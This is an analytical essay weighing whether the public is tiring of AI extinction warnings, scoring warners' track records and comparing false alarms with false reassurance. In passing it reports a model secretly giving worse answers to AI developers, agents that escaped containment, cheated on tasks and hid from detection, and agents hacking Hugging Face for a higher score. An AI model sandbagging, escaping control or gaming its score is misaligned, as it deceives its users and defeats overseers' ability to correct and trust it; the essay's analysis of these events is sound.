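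Two polls taken eight months apart cannot show whether audiences are tiring of AI warnings, because they used different questions, pollsters and samples. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53 percent of adults in an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters in June 2026 thought extinction from AI was likely.

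### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model and withheld it from the public, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had defended the staged release before Congress. Both men later helped found Anthropic.

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

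Nobody seems to have counted how often critics held GPT-2 against Anthropic. Two detailed articles compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos announcement with GPT-2 and drew opposite conclusions. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likened the announcement to OpenAI's "early playbook". It noted that the world had welcomed GPT-2's successors and adjusted to their faults, and found "elements of a publicity stunt" in Anthropic's approach, though it allowed that the caution might be justified. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasted the two cases, arguing that Anthropic had produced real evidence this time. Even this sympathetic article attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, so the 2019 headlines are remembered better than OpenAI's own announcement.

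Several people with relevant experience took the danger seriously. The developer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but that he expected the caution to be warranted in this case. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said the AI-written security reports he received had been obviously wrong and "kind of funny" until "the world switched" and they became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg were describing AI tools in general, so their evidence supports the trend Anthropic warned about more than its claims about one model.

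The evidence that outsiders could check was much better than in 2019. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting the flaw. On a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

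Readers can check a flaw in public code without trusting Anthropic. Suppose a listener had read GPT-2's delay as a bold warning that failed, leaving her with 18 percent trust. If Anthropic had a 90 percent chance of producing such flaws if its claims were sound and a 10 percent chance if they were hype, seeing them would raise her trust to 67 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a few checkable results can outweigh an old false alarm. Readers still had to take most of the announcement on trust. Anthropic said it had found "thousands" of serious flaws and that 99 percent of them were still unrepaired, but it had not said how many anyone had validated.

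Later that spring or in early summer, Anthropic released two versions of an updated model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, while the public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with filters that refuse requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to develop safeguards before making such models widely available, so this release doesn't make the April warning a false alarm.

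The angriest reaction to the release of Fable 5 was about hidden restrictions rather than false alarms. The model at first gave deliberately worse answers to people building advanced AI without telling them, which the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the model so that it would tell users. Some observers still suspected that the emphasis on safety was meant to persuade customers that Anthropic had the most powerful technology.

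### Three resignations

People who resign over safety post similar warnings on X, which makes the warnings fairly easy to compare. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the number of views for three of them.

| Who resigned | Warning | Views | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | Little |
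| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours | Little |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days | Immediate, from both US parties and in Britain |

Coxon, who resigned after Sharma, reached about a hundred times as many people. Without his resignation, the numbers would look like a clear case of audience fatigue. He had worked on the early stage of training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had already said much the same thing. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, according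 to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

Lichtenberg contrasts this with 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks but senators rarely mentioned extinction. That slightly exaggerates the change, since senators invited Amodei and Yoshua Bengio to testify two months after Hinton left. Legislators have become more willing to repeat the warnings, but they haven't yet done much about them. The bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September to ban superintelligent AI has not become law.

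Journalists did not use the earlier resignations to dismiss Coxon's. CBS, the BBC and the *Guardian* covered the story, and Lichtenberg listed Coxon's forerunners to ask why this warning had spread much further. Researchers at Anthropic also backed him. Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of more than 10 percent, and a colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They know more about the company than outsiders do, although colleagues may share the same mistakes.

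### Other explanations for the response

Coxon's reach would be evidence of the warners' credibility only if nothing else could explain it, and at least three other things could.

The first is opposition to data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Three polling organizations found that American opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71 percent of people in two polls opposed having one built nearby, and 77 percent in another worried about higher electricity bills. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, moved to pause or restrict construction. A politician could therefore gain by attacking the AI industry without believing the warnings about extinction. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and reached only a million people, so this opposition can't be the whole explanation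 unless it needed several more months to build.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July and the other incidents of the summer are another possible explanation. They gave Coxon's readers recent examples of AI agents escaping control, which Leike's and Sharma's readers lacked. They don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI in general, though. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in late September. In May, before the incidents, 71 percent of Americans already told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. The incidents may have raised fear of extinction in particular, but the September polls came after both the incidents and Coxon's post, so they can't separate the two effects.

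The third explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible when they hear it often, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. This can happen whether the claim is true or false. Economists describe a related process, the information cascade, in which people sensibly copy one another instead of relying on their own judgment.

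Suppose each reader's own impression of a warning is right 70 percent of the time, and readers decide one at a time whether to share it, after seeing what earlier readers did. If the first two share it, the third should share it even if her own impression is unfavorable, because two impressions outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a million shares may reflect the judgment of only two people. In this example the crowd settles on the right answer about 84 percent of the time, which is better than one reader but much worse than a million people judging independently.

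Cascades often start because of arbitrary events, such as which accounts share a post first, so a cascade could explain why Coxon reached so many more people than Sharma with a similar message. A cascade would start more easily among people already angry about data centers or worried by the summer's incidents, so the three explanations may all be partly right.

Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same quiet years and the same incidents, so the warnings' track record can't explain the gap unless the groups scored it differently. Pew figures reposted by prorevnews (2026) show that Republicans' general concern about AI fell nine points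 between 2023 and 2025. That could be fatigue, but the election of a Republican president who favored rapid AI development explains it at least as well.

### Why attention is not trust

A view count includes people who believed Coxon, people who thought he was ridiculous and people who scrolled past. People can also believe a warning without much trust in those giving it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers are consistent, because someone who thinks the companies are reckless has more reason to fear what they are building.

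A poll that month by Public First for Politico came closer to measuring trust in the warnings themselves. About half of respondents said that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, and 26 percent called the warnings marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But this question was about sincerity, and a respondent could think Amodei was honest but a bad forecaster.

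Belief doesn't always lead to action either. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. SmarterArticles describes people who read the warnings in September and then, perhaps within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an email. Using the chatbot isn't necessarily irrational, since one person's email makes no difference to the risk, but it means high concern in a poll may have few consequences.

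### Between none and nine

The number of unfulfilled warnings that audiences had heard before Coxon's depends on what we count.

| What counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Major warnings of harm whose deadline passed without it | 0 or 1 |
| Safety-motivated exits and mass statements from leading AI companies since 2023 | At least 4 |
| Broad hazards that made headlines, as the headline coder counts them | 5 |
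| The four exits and statements, plus GPT-2, the pause letter, the extinction statement, Amodei's biological warning and Mythos | At least 9 |

The possible failure in the first row is Amodei's biological warning, which some coders would classify as possibly prevented. The exits and mass statements come from Lichtenberg, who considers Coxon's resignation at least the fifth. Counting every interview and repeated forecast could easily give a much higher number.

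Whichever count we use, it is only a minimum for how many unfulfilled warnings audiences will tolerate, because the public and legislators were still responding when the latest warning came. Some of the warnings have also been partly confirmed, so they aren't an unbroken run of failures. We therefore can't tell from the count whether audiences would respond to a tenth warning or a twentieth.

Tolerating an AI warning has also required little of most people beyond the time it takes to read it. In the Public First poll, 48 percent said that AI was good enough and that development should pause, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. Respondents gave up nothing by supporting a pause, and that support might fall quickly if a pause delayed a new medicine or put people out of work. By contrast, the organizations in Project Glasswing had to do some work in response to a warning, and they found real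 flaws to repair.

If audiences grew tired of AI warnings, concern would fall at once in several polls that had kept the same questions, among both liberals and conservatives, and people would give failed warnings as their reason. Trust would fall most in sources whose dated warnings had expired. Legislators who responded to Coxon would ignore a similar warning from someone equally well placed, even if data centers were still unpopular. Amodei's botnet warning will be a good test when it expires in September 2027. If nothing like it has happened by then, Public First could repeat its question about sincerity. With samples of about 2,000 people, a rise from 26 to 30 percent in the share calling the warnings marketing would probably be too large to be chance.

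## Which warners gained or lost credibility

Polls about AI risk mostly treat people who warn of it as one group, but their individual credibility has changed in very different ways since 2019. Official roles, prizes and invitations to testify suggest that institutions take someone seriously, while a large audience shows only that the person is famous. Public attacks that cite a failed prediction suggest that the person has lost credibility. Institutional recognition and public attacks are both imperfect measures of trust. For example, a prize may reward work done decades before the warning, and officials sometimes consult people they disagree with.

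### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton had already made a bad forecast. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years (The Star, *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025). An economist told Fortune (2026) that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about 10 percent in ten years and that there was a huge shortage.

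Hinton has admitted that he spoke too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he says he meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he has also said he was off by about a factor of three, which would move the deadline from 2021 to 2031. A coder should mark the original forecast as expired and enter the new one separately. The new forecast is also weaker, because Hinton now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

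With the earlier rates for bold warnings, this failure would cut a listener's trust in his forecasts from 50 to 18 percent. That drop is harsh if he meant only image analysis, since hospitals may hire more radiologists even when software reads scans well. But by saying "completely obvious", he left himself very little room for error. He has also been wrong in the other direction. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had previously thought general AI was decades away, as Lichtenberg notes.

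Critics use the radiology forecast against Hinton. In October 2024, just after he won the Nobel Prize in physics, a young doctor whose job he had expected to disappear wrote about the forecast in The New Republic and said that Hinton was gaining a reputation as an alarmist. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said, "All of his predictions have been wrong" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang can't yet be right about all of them, because Hinton's range for when AI will become smarter than people runs until 2043.

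Huang also said that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The bus comparison is a good argument for acting on a 10 percent risk, but Huang's complaint was about where the 10 percent came from. Staying off a bus is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down AI. Hinton also replied that people had dismissed rogue agents talking to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". To credit him for this, a coder would need to find a statement in which he predicted it.

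None of this seems to have hurt his credibility with officials. He was due to warn an informal European Council summit about superintelligence in November 2026, according to Sanganee (2026) in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*. The article's headline, in the Danish newspaper *B.T.*, has him warning that AI will kill us in three years. This is far more certain than his own published figure, and critics could easily cite it in 2029 as another failed prediction.

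### Bengio, Russell and Tegmark

Yoshua Bengio has gained more official standing than any other independent warner. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries and international organizations support, according to the World Economic Forum. He also co-chairs a scientific panel on AI whose 40 members are listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The UN General Assembly approved the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026).

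Yoshua Bengio's warnings have become blunter. In BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he described agents that had broken out of containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight that week, while the United States rejected regulation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Bengio therefore has high standing at the UN, but he has not won over the US government, which has the most influence over the leading companies.

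The incidents of 2026 partly confirm his warning about control, but he has given few dates or thresholds for scoring the rest. In a statement published by the United Nations, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a claim about what scientists know, so years without a catastrophe could not refute it. In October he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards and record containment failures. Such a record would make later warnings about control much easier to score.

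Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, testified beside Bengio and Dario Amodei in July 2023. His main warning is that a machine pursuing a badly specified objective may do serious harm and resist anyone who tries to stop it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face for a better score fit the first part of this warning fairly well, though he gave no date for it. Russell was already eminent in 2019, so it is hard to tell whether his standing has changed.

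Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The letter made the institute famous, and Tegmark took part in a closed Senate forum on AI later that year. Critics have mostly attacked the institute's evidence and funding. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* notes that a $10 million donation from Elon Musk launched the institute in 2015, and that Musk's foundation supplied €3.5 million of its €4 million in funding in 2021. Musk launched his own AI company a few months after the letter, so although the institute is a charity that sells nothing, it had a donor with a commercial interest in AI.

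### Yudkowsky and the missing dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone will die. He won't say when, so critics can't point to a deadline he missed, and there is no date by which he would have to admit he was wrong. Techdirt guesses that people like him never will, even if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

Refusing to give dates also limits how much credit he can gain. Suppose two people warn of an AI disaster that humanity would survive. One gives it a 40 percent chance of happening within two years. The other says only that it will happen. A listener takes this to mean some time in the next 50 years, with an equal chance each year, which gives 4 percent for the same two years. A sceptic says 1 percent. If the listener compares each warner separately with the sceptic, starting with 50 percent trust in the warner,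 her trust changes as follows.

| | Disaster within two years | No disaster within two years |
|---|---|---|
| **Warner who gave a date** | 98% | 38% |
| **Warner who gave no date** | 80% | 49% |

The undated warner can lose one percentage point or gain 30. These figures depend on the 50-year period, which the listener had to assume because the warning had no date. If she had assumed ten years, the warner would have lost more for the two quiet years and gained more from a disaster.

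The sympathetic writer who searched for failed predictions in 2024 likewise advised others who warn about AI to make fewer and less specific forecasts, so that critics would have less to attack. This would probably work, but it would make the warnings less useful, because a government applying the cost-loss rule needs to know the chance of harm over some period. It would also strengthen the charge that the warnings are unfalsifiable.

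Yudkowsky may not know when the danger will arrive, but he could still give a forecast that people can score, such as a 10 percent chance by one date and 50 percent by a much later one. He has done this on other questions. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more, while Paul Christiano settled on about 8 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both had thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it about twice the probability, which is modest evidence that he had the better sense of how fast AI was progressing.

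### Kokotajlo and Christiano

Unlike Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo publishes dates, grades his own forecasts and reports his errors. His record of forecasting the technology is good. *AI 2027* had about a million visitors in its first few weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, but neither fact shows that anyone believed it.

One drawback of giving dates is that other people simplify them. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, introduced *AI 2027* as a forecast of AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. Readers who remember that summary but not Kokotajlo's later median will call the forecast a clear failure if AGI has not arrived by 2028.

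In 2024 the US government made Christiano head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. In Toronto he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years and of "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The 12 months end in November 2027, but "meaningful" could be 1 percent or 20, so we may learn very little from a year without a takeover. He and Hinton also described training from human feedback, a method he helped to develop, as a temporary band-aid. People rarely belittle their best-known work for publicity, so this is some evidence that he is sincere.

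| Warner | What a coder can score | Official roles, honors and testimony | Attack citing a failed prediction | Standing since 2019, and likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Radiologists: expired. AI smarter than people: open | Nobel Prize; European Council invitation | Yes, in 2024 and 2026 | Up among officials, because of credentials; no good evidence on public trust |
| Bengio | Loss of control: partly confirmed, undated | UN panel; International AI Safety Report; Senate; Security Council | No good evidence | Up strongly outside the US government, because of credentials |
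| Russell | Badly specified objectives: partly confirmed, undated | Senate | Unclear | High throughout; change unclear |
| Tegmark | Pause letter: partly confirmed, undated | Senate forum | Critics mostly cite evidence and funding | More famous, because of the letter; trust unclear |
| Yudkowsky | Extinction: open, undated. Olympiad: better than Christiano | No comparable role | Critics mostly cite motives and evidence | More famous; no good evidence on trust |
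| Kokotajlo | Technology mostly right, harms mostly wrong | Vice president read his scenario | Newspapers reported a delayed date in 2026 | Up among people who follow forecasts, because of accuracy |
| Christiano | Takeover: open until November 2029 | US AI Safety Institute | Too early | Too early to judge |

### Accuracy, credentials and money

Accuracy explains the standing of some warners but not others. Kokotajlo's 2021 story is the main reason people take his later one seriously. But Hinton received more invitations after his best-known prediction failed to come true by its deadline. Accuracy doesn't explain Bengio's UN post either, because the General Assembly approved the panel five months before the break-in at Hugging Face made his warnings about control look more accurate.

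Credentials explain those two cases much better. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that people most trusted university AI researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, published the survey, so another pollster should repeat it. Twenty percent of respondents trusted nobody, as did 30 percent of those very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so being frightened of AI evidently doesn't make people trust those who warn about it.

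Kokotajlo has no prize or professorship to compare with Hinton's, so credentials can't explain his rise. Audiences also can't use credentials to decide which expert to believe, since Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called talk of AI doom dangerous.

The third explanation is that people trust warners who have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Bengio's research nonprofit, LawZero, takes money from charities such as the Gates Foundation. Yudkowsky and Amodei fit this explanation less well. Yudkowsky has no AI product, yet Techdirt treats him as worse than an executive, arguing that panic is his product and source of income. Senators heard Amodei beside Bengio and Russell, although his company stood to gain or lose billions from the senators' decisions.

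We can't properly separate these causes because there are so few warners and they differ in so many ways. An experiment could separate them by showing participants the same warning with different descriptions of who wrote it.

### Amodei, Clark and the marketing charge

Pollsters have asked about company executives by name but don't seem to have asked about Hinton. In April 2026, Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that 12 percent of adults viewed Amodei favorably, 13 percent viewed him unfavorably, and half were not familiar with him.

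Amodei did worse in an August poll by CNBC and Generation Lab, which asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. More than three in four distrusted him, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at only 35 percent, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, and 69 percent distrusted Sam Altman.

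The 2026 polls can't show whether Amodei's warnings raised or lowered trust in him, because there is no earlier poll to compare them with. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) puts trust in Altman at 31 percent and distrust at 69 percent. These add up to 100, so respondents apparently had no "never heard of him" option. If half of them didn't know Amodei and all of those chose "don't trust", nearly half of the people who did know him may have trusted him. Anthropic itself ranked 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible companies in May, Axios (2026) reported.

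Amodei's own explanation is that Americans always suspect technology companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", according to Common Dreams (2026). The usual suspicion is that the warnings are advertising. Techdirt accused Altman of this in 2023, writing "The paranoia is the marketing". The argument is that a company selling powerful technology risks little by calling it frightening, because investors and future employees want to be part of something that important. Jones adds that each new alarm makes people wonder whether the company is about to sell shares, and that talk of extinction distracts from everyday harms such as copyright theft and bias.

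Some evidence fits the charge. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Amodei's warnings did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares when the company went public in the fall of 2026. One investor she interviewed compared the rush to the last plane out of Saigon, with people buying because they were afraid of what was coming. So a company can sell shares despite frightening warnings, and the warnings may even help, but this doesn't show that Amodei gave them for that purpose.

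In the 1880s Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse sold, while insisting that his own direct current was safe. We would expect a self-interested warning to target a rival's product in this way. AI companies warn about their own products, which is much odder, but they also do something closer to what Edison did. Altman said in 2023 that other developers would not apply some of the safety limits that OpenAI did, and Anthropic argues that it should keep developing AI in case China gets there first. Hinton told Kennedy that he was glad Anthropic was warning people but wasn't convinced by its argument about China.

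Defenders reply that such warnings invite regulation and reduce revenue. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Claude Mythos Preview, and it has postponed training its next model. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a company using fear as advertising would be to do the same. If a sincere company would accept such a delay 60 percent of the time and an advertiser would do so 20 percent of the time, the delay raises a listener's belief in the company's sincerity from 50 to 75 percent. If the advertiser would accept the delay 50 percent of the time because it expected investors to reward it, the listener's belief rises only to 55 percent. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delays, so the lower figure may be more accurate.

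What people said before they had much to sell is better evidence of their sincerity. Techdirt mocks Altman for saying in 2016 that he stored guns, gold and gas masks, and that an attack by AI was one of the disasters his friends discussed. He said this years before ChatGPT, so he can't have invented the fear to promote it, though OpenAI already existed and was looking for talented staff. Hinton and Bengio, who have no chatbot to sell, also give much the same warnings as the companies.

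Jack Clark briefed the UN Security Council on behalf of Anthropic in 2023, but a year later he publicly questioned his own record of predicting when AI harms would arrive. Someone who treated warnings purely as advertising would have had little reason to do that. It should make him a more credible source on the limits of his forecasts, though there is no good evidence of what the public thinks of him.

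A good forecasting record answers Huang's attack on Hinton's competence but not the marketing charge, which is about motives. If Amodei's botnet warning comes true, he will look like a better forecaster, but someone who thinks he wants rules that hurt his competitors will have no reason to change their mind, because an enemy in Sobel's sense also tells the truth when it suits him. Rules and safety claims that outsiders can check would do more to address that doubt than another correct prediction.

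### When one warner is wrong

One person's mistake should damage others' credibility only as far as they share the same reasoning or interests. Suppose a listener has 50 percent trust in both Hinton and Bengio, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they are right or wrong together because they rely on the same ideas. If a failed forecast cuts her trust in Hinton to 18 percent, her trust in Bengio should fall to 37 percent. The radiology forecast was Hinton's alone, so it should barely affect her trust in Bengio. Journalists are often less careful. Techdirt put Altman, Yudkowsky and the pause letter's signers into one "playbook", while *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) judged the industry's apocalyptic voices together and found them "harder to dismiss". Warners also rely directly on each other's statements. Bengio told the Security Council that the companies themselves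 admit their products pose catastrophic risks, and if those admissions turned out to be advertising, that part of his case would fail too.

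## Whether false reassurance is punished as heavily as false alarm

People who play down AI risk also have track records, which we can check against the same outcomes as warnings. When Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent and Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls the danger overblown, each gains any relative trust the other loses. But consistent scoring penalizes false reassurance and false alarms very differently.

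### What consistent scoring requires

Suppose one source gives a harm a 10 percent chance, another gives it 1 percent, and a listener trusts them equally. If nothing happens, the ratio of the listener's trust in the first source to trust in the second is multiplied by 0.90/0.99, or 0.909. If the harm occurs, the ratio is multiplied by 10. The table shows how trust in the second source changes from 50 percent, and what happens if it makes a stronger reassuring claim.

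| Chance the reassuring source gave | Trust if nothing happens | Trust if the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 1% |
| Zero | 53% | 0% |

Flatly denying a rare harm is a poor choice for a sceptic whose audience tracks accuracy. A sceptic who says "impossible" instead of "very unlikely" gains almost no credibility if proved right and loses all of it if proved wrong.

Few audiences see a sceptic proved wrong about rare harms, because those harms seldom happen. If the 10 percent figure is correct, there is a 35 percent chance that none of ten separate harms of this kind happens. The listener would then have 72 percent trust in the sceptic, who was wrong. A sceptic who wrongly dismisses extinction is even less likely to lose trust, because nobody would survive to judge the mistake.

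### Missed tornadoes and lying gremlins

The US Weather Service warns of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, and about three-quarters of its warnings are false alarms. That is roughly seven false alarms for every missed tornado, so people have far more experience with false alarms than with misses.

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied both false alarms and missed tornadoes. They asked people in a large regional survey how accurate their tornado warnings were, how much they trusted the Weather Service and what they would do if they received a warning. They then matched the answers to the agency's records of warnings and storms. An earlier conference version (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions.

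People who thought the tornado warning system was less accurate trusted the agency less, and people who trusted the agency less were less likely to say they would protect themselves. Their impressions of the system's accuracy depended partly on the errors they had experienced and partly on their knowledge and background. This is decent evidence that errors reduce trust, but it links trust only to overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether false alarms or missed tornadoes do more damage. Also, when the agency misses a tornado, it gives no warning, which is different from telling people they are safe.

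The casualty figures don't clearly show which error is worse. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning time affect deaths and injuries by about the same amount.

A laboratory experiment separates the two errors better. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) gave 207 people $25 each and told them the chance of drawing a black ball, which would cost them $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection. Players could bid for a hint from one of a group of cartoon gremlins. Honest gremlins told the truth, while dishonest ones either always said the ball was black or always said it was white. The players knew how many of each type were in the group, but not which gremlin would speak.

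Suppose the chance of a black ball is 10 percent and one of three gremlins is dishonest. Without a hint, the best choice is to go unprotected, which loses $2 on average. If the dishonest gremlin always says "black", players who follow the hints pay for protection on 40 percent of draws. This also costs $2 on average, so the hint is worth nothing. If the dishonest gremlin always says "white", following the hints costs only $1, so the hint is worth $1. When the chance of a black ball is 50 percent, the hint is instead worth $1.67 with the false alarmist and nothing with the false reassurer.

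If a source is wrong about the same share of safe cases as dangerous ones, its false reassurance does more damage than its false alarms exactly when the chance of harm exceeds the cost-loss ratio. People who think AI is dangerous enough to justify expensive precautions should therefore worry more about false reassurance, while those who disagree should worry more about false alarms.

The players didn't follow this rule. Their bids fell by about the same amount for either kind of dishonest gremlin, whatever the chance of a black ball. When that chance was only 10 or 20 percent, they were too tolerant of false alarms. They overpaid by 61 cents on average for hints spoiled only by false alarms, but bid about the right amount for hints spoiled only by false reassurance.

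Ugarov and colleagues think many players simply counted liars. Of the 206 who explained their decisions, 70 mentioned the presence or share of dishonest gremlins. This habit also made players distrust good news. If a group contains only honest gremlins and ones that always say "black", a hint of "white" must be true. Yet 28 percent of players bought protection after hearing "white" from such a group, compared with 5 percent when every gremlin was honest.

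These players chose a source before it had misled them, so the experiment measures demand for advice, not how heavily people punish a source for its errors. Ugarov and colleagues suspect that experience could change the result, since a smoke alarm that never misses a fire may seem less attractive after a year of false alarms.

### The L'Aquila trial

The best-known punishment for false reassurance followed an earthquake that killed more than 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila on April 6, 2009. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and six days before the earthquake, government advisers met there to assess the danger. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favorable sign because they released energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Relatives later said some victims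 had stayed indoors because of this reassurance.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

Scorers should follow the appeal in separating scientists who called a major earthquake unlikely from De Bernardinis, who went much further and whose explanation was bad science. Most swarms of small tremors end without a major earthquake, so a scientist who called one unlikely could have been right about the odds. If courts convict everyone who called an event unlikely whenever it happens, advisers have a strong reason to warn about everything or to stop advising. The physicist who chaired Italy's commission on major risks resigned after the first verdict.

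False alarm also had legal consequences in L'Aquila. The authorities reported Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who had been predicting an earthquake from radon gas measurements, for spreading alarm after one of his predictions failed. He was never convicted. In this case the reassurance brought the heavier penalty, but it was also followed by hundreds of deaths, while the false alarm had only frightened people.

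### Coding the reassurances about AI

The coding sheet works for reassurances with a few changes. A reassurance fails if the harm occurs within the stated time, holds if the time runs out without it, and is open until then. A reassurance that held deserves little credit if other people prevented the harm, as engineers did with the Y2K bug.

Several reassurances about AI have held up. GPT-2 itself caused no known disaster, as those who urged OpenAI to publish it in 2019 predicted. The 2025 trial gave good support to those who said that beginners would find laboratory work much harder than answering questions. Inverting the ratio used earlier for that result raises a listener's trust in them from 50 to 60 percent. But inverting the ratio for the freelance result lowers trust from 50 to 11 percent in someone who expected slow progress.

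Some of the clearest failures are claims about what AI would never do. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves. His broader view that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence is still open, as is his statement to the BBC in June 2023 that AI will not take over the world. He called the idea of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". A coder should enter the three claims separately, because LeCun's mistake about the table is only modest evidence about whether AI will take over.

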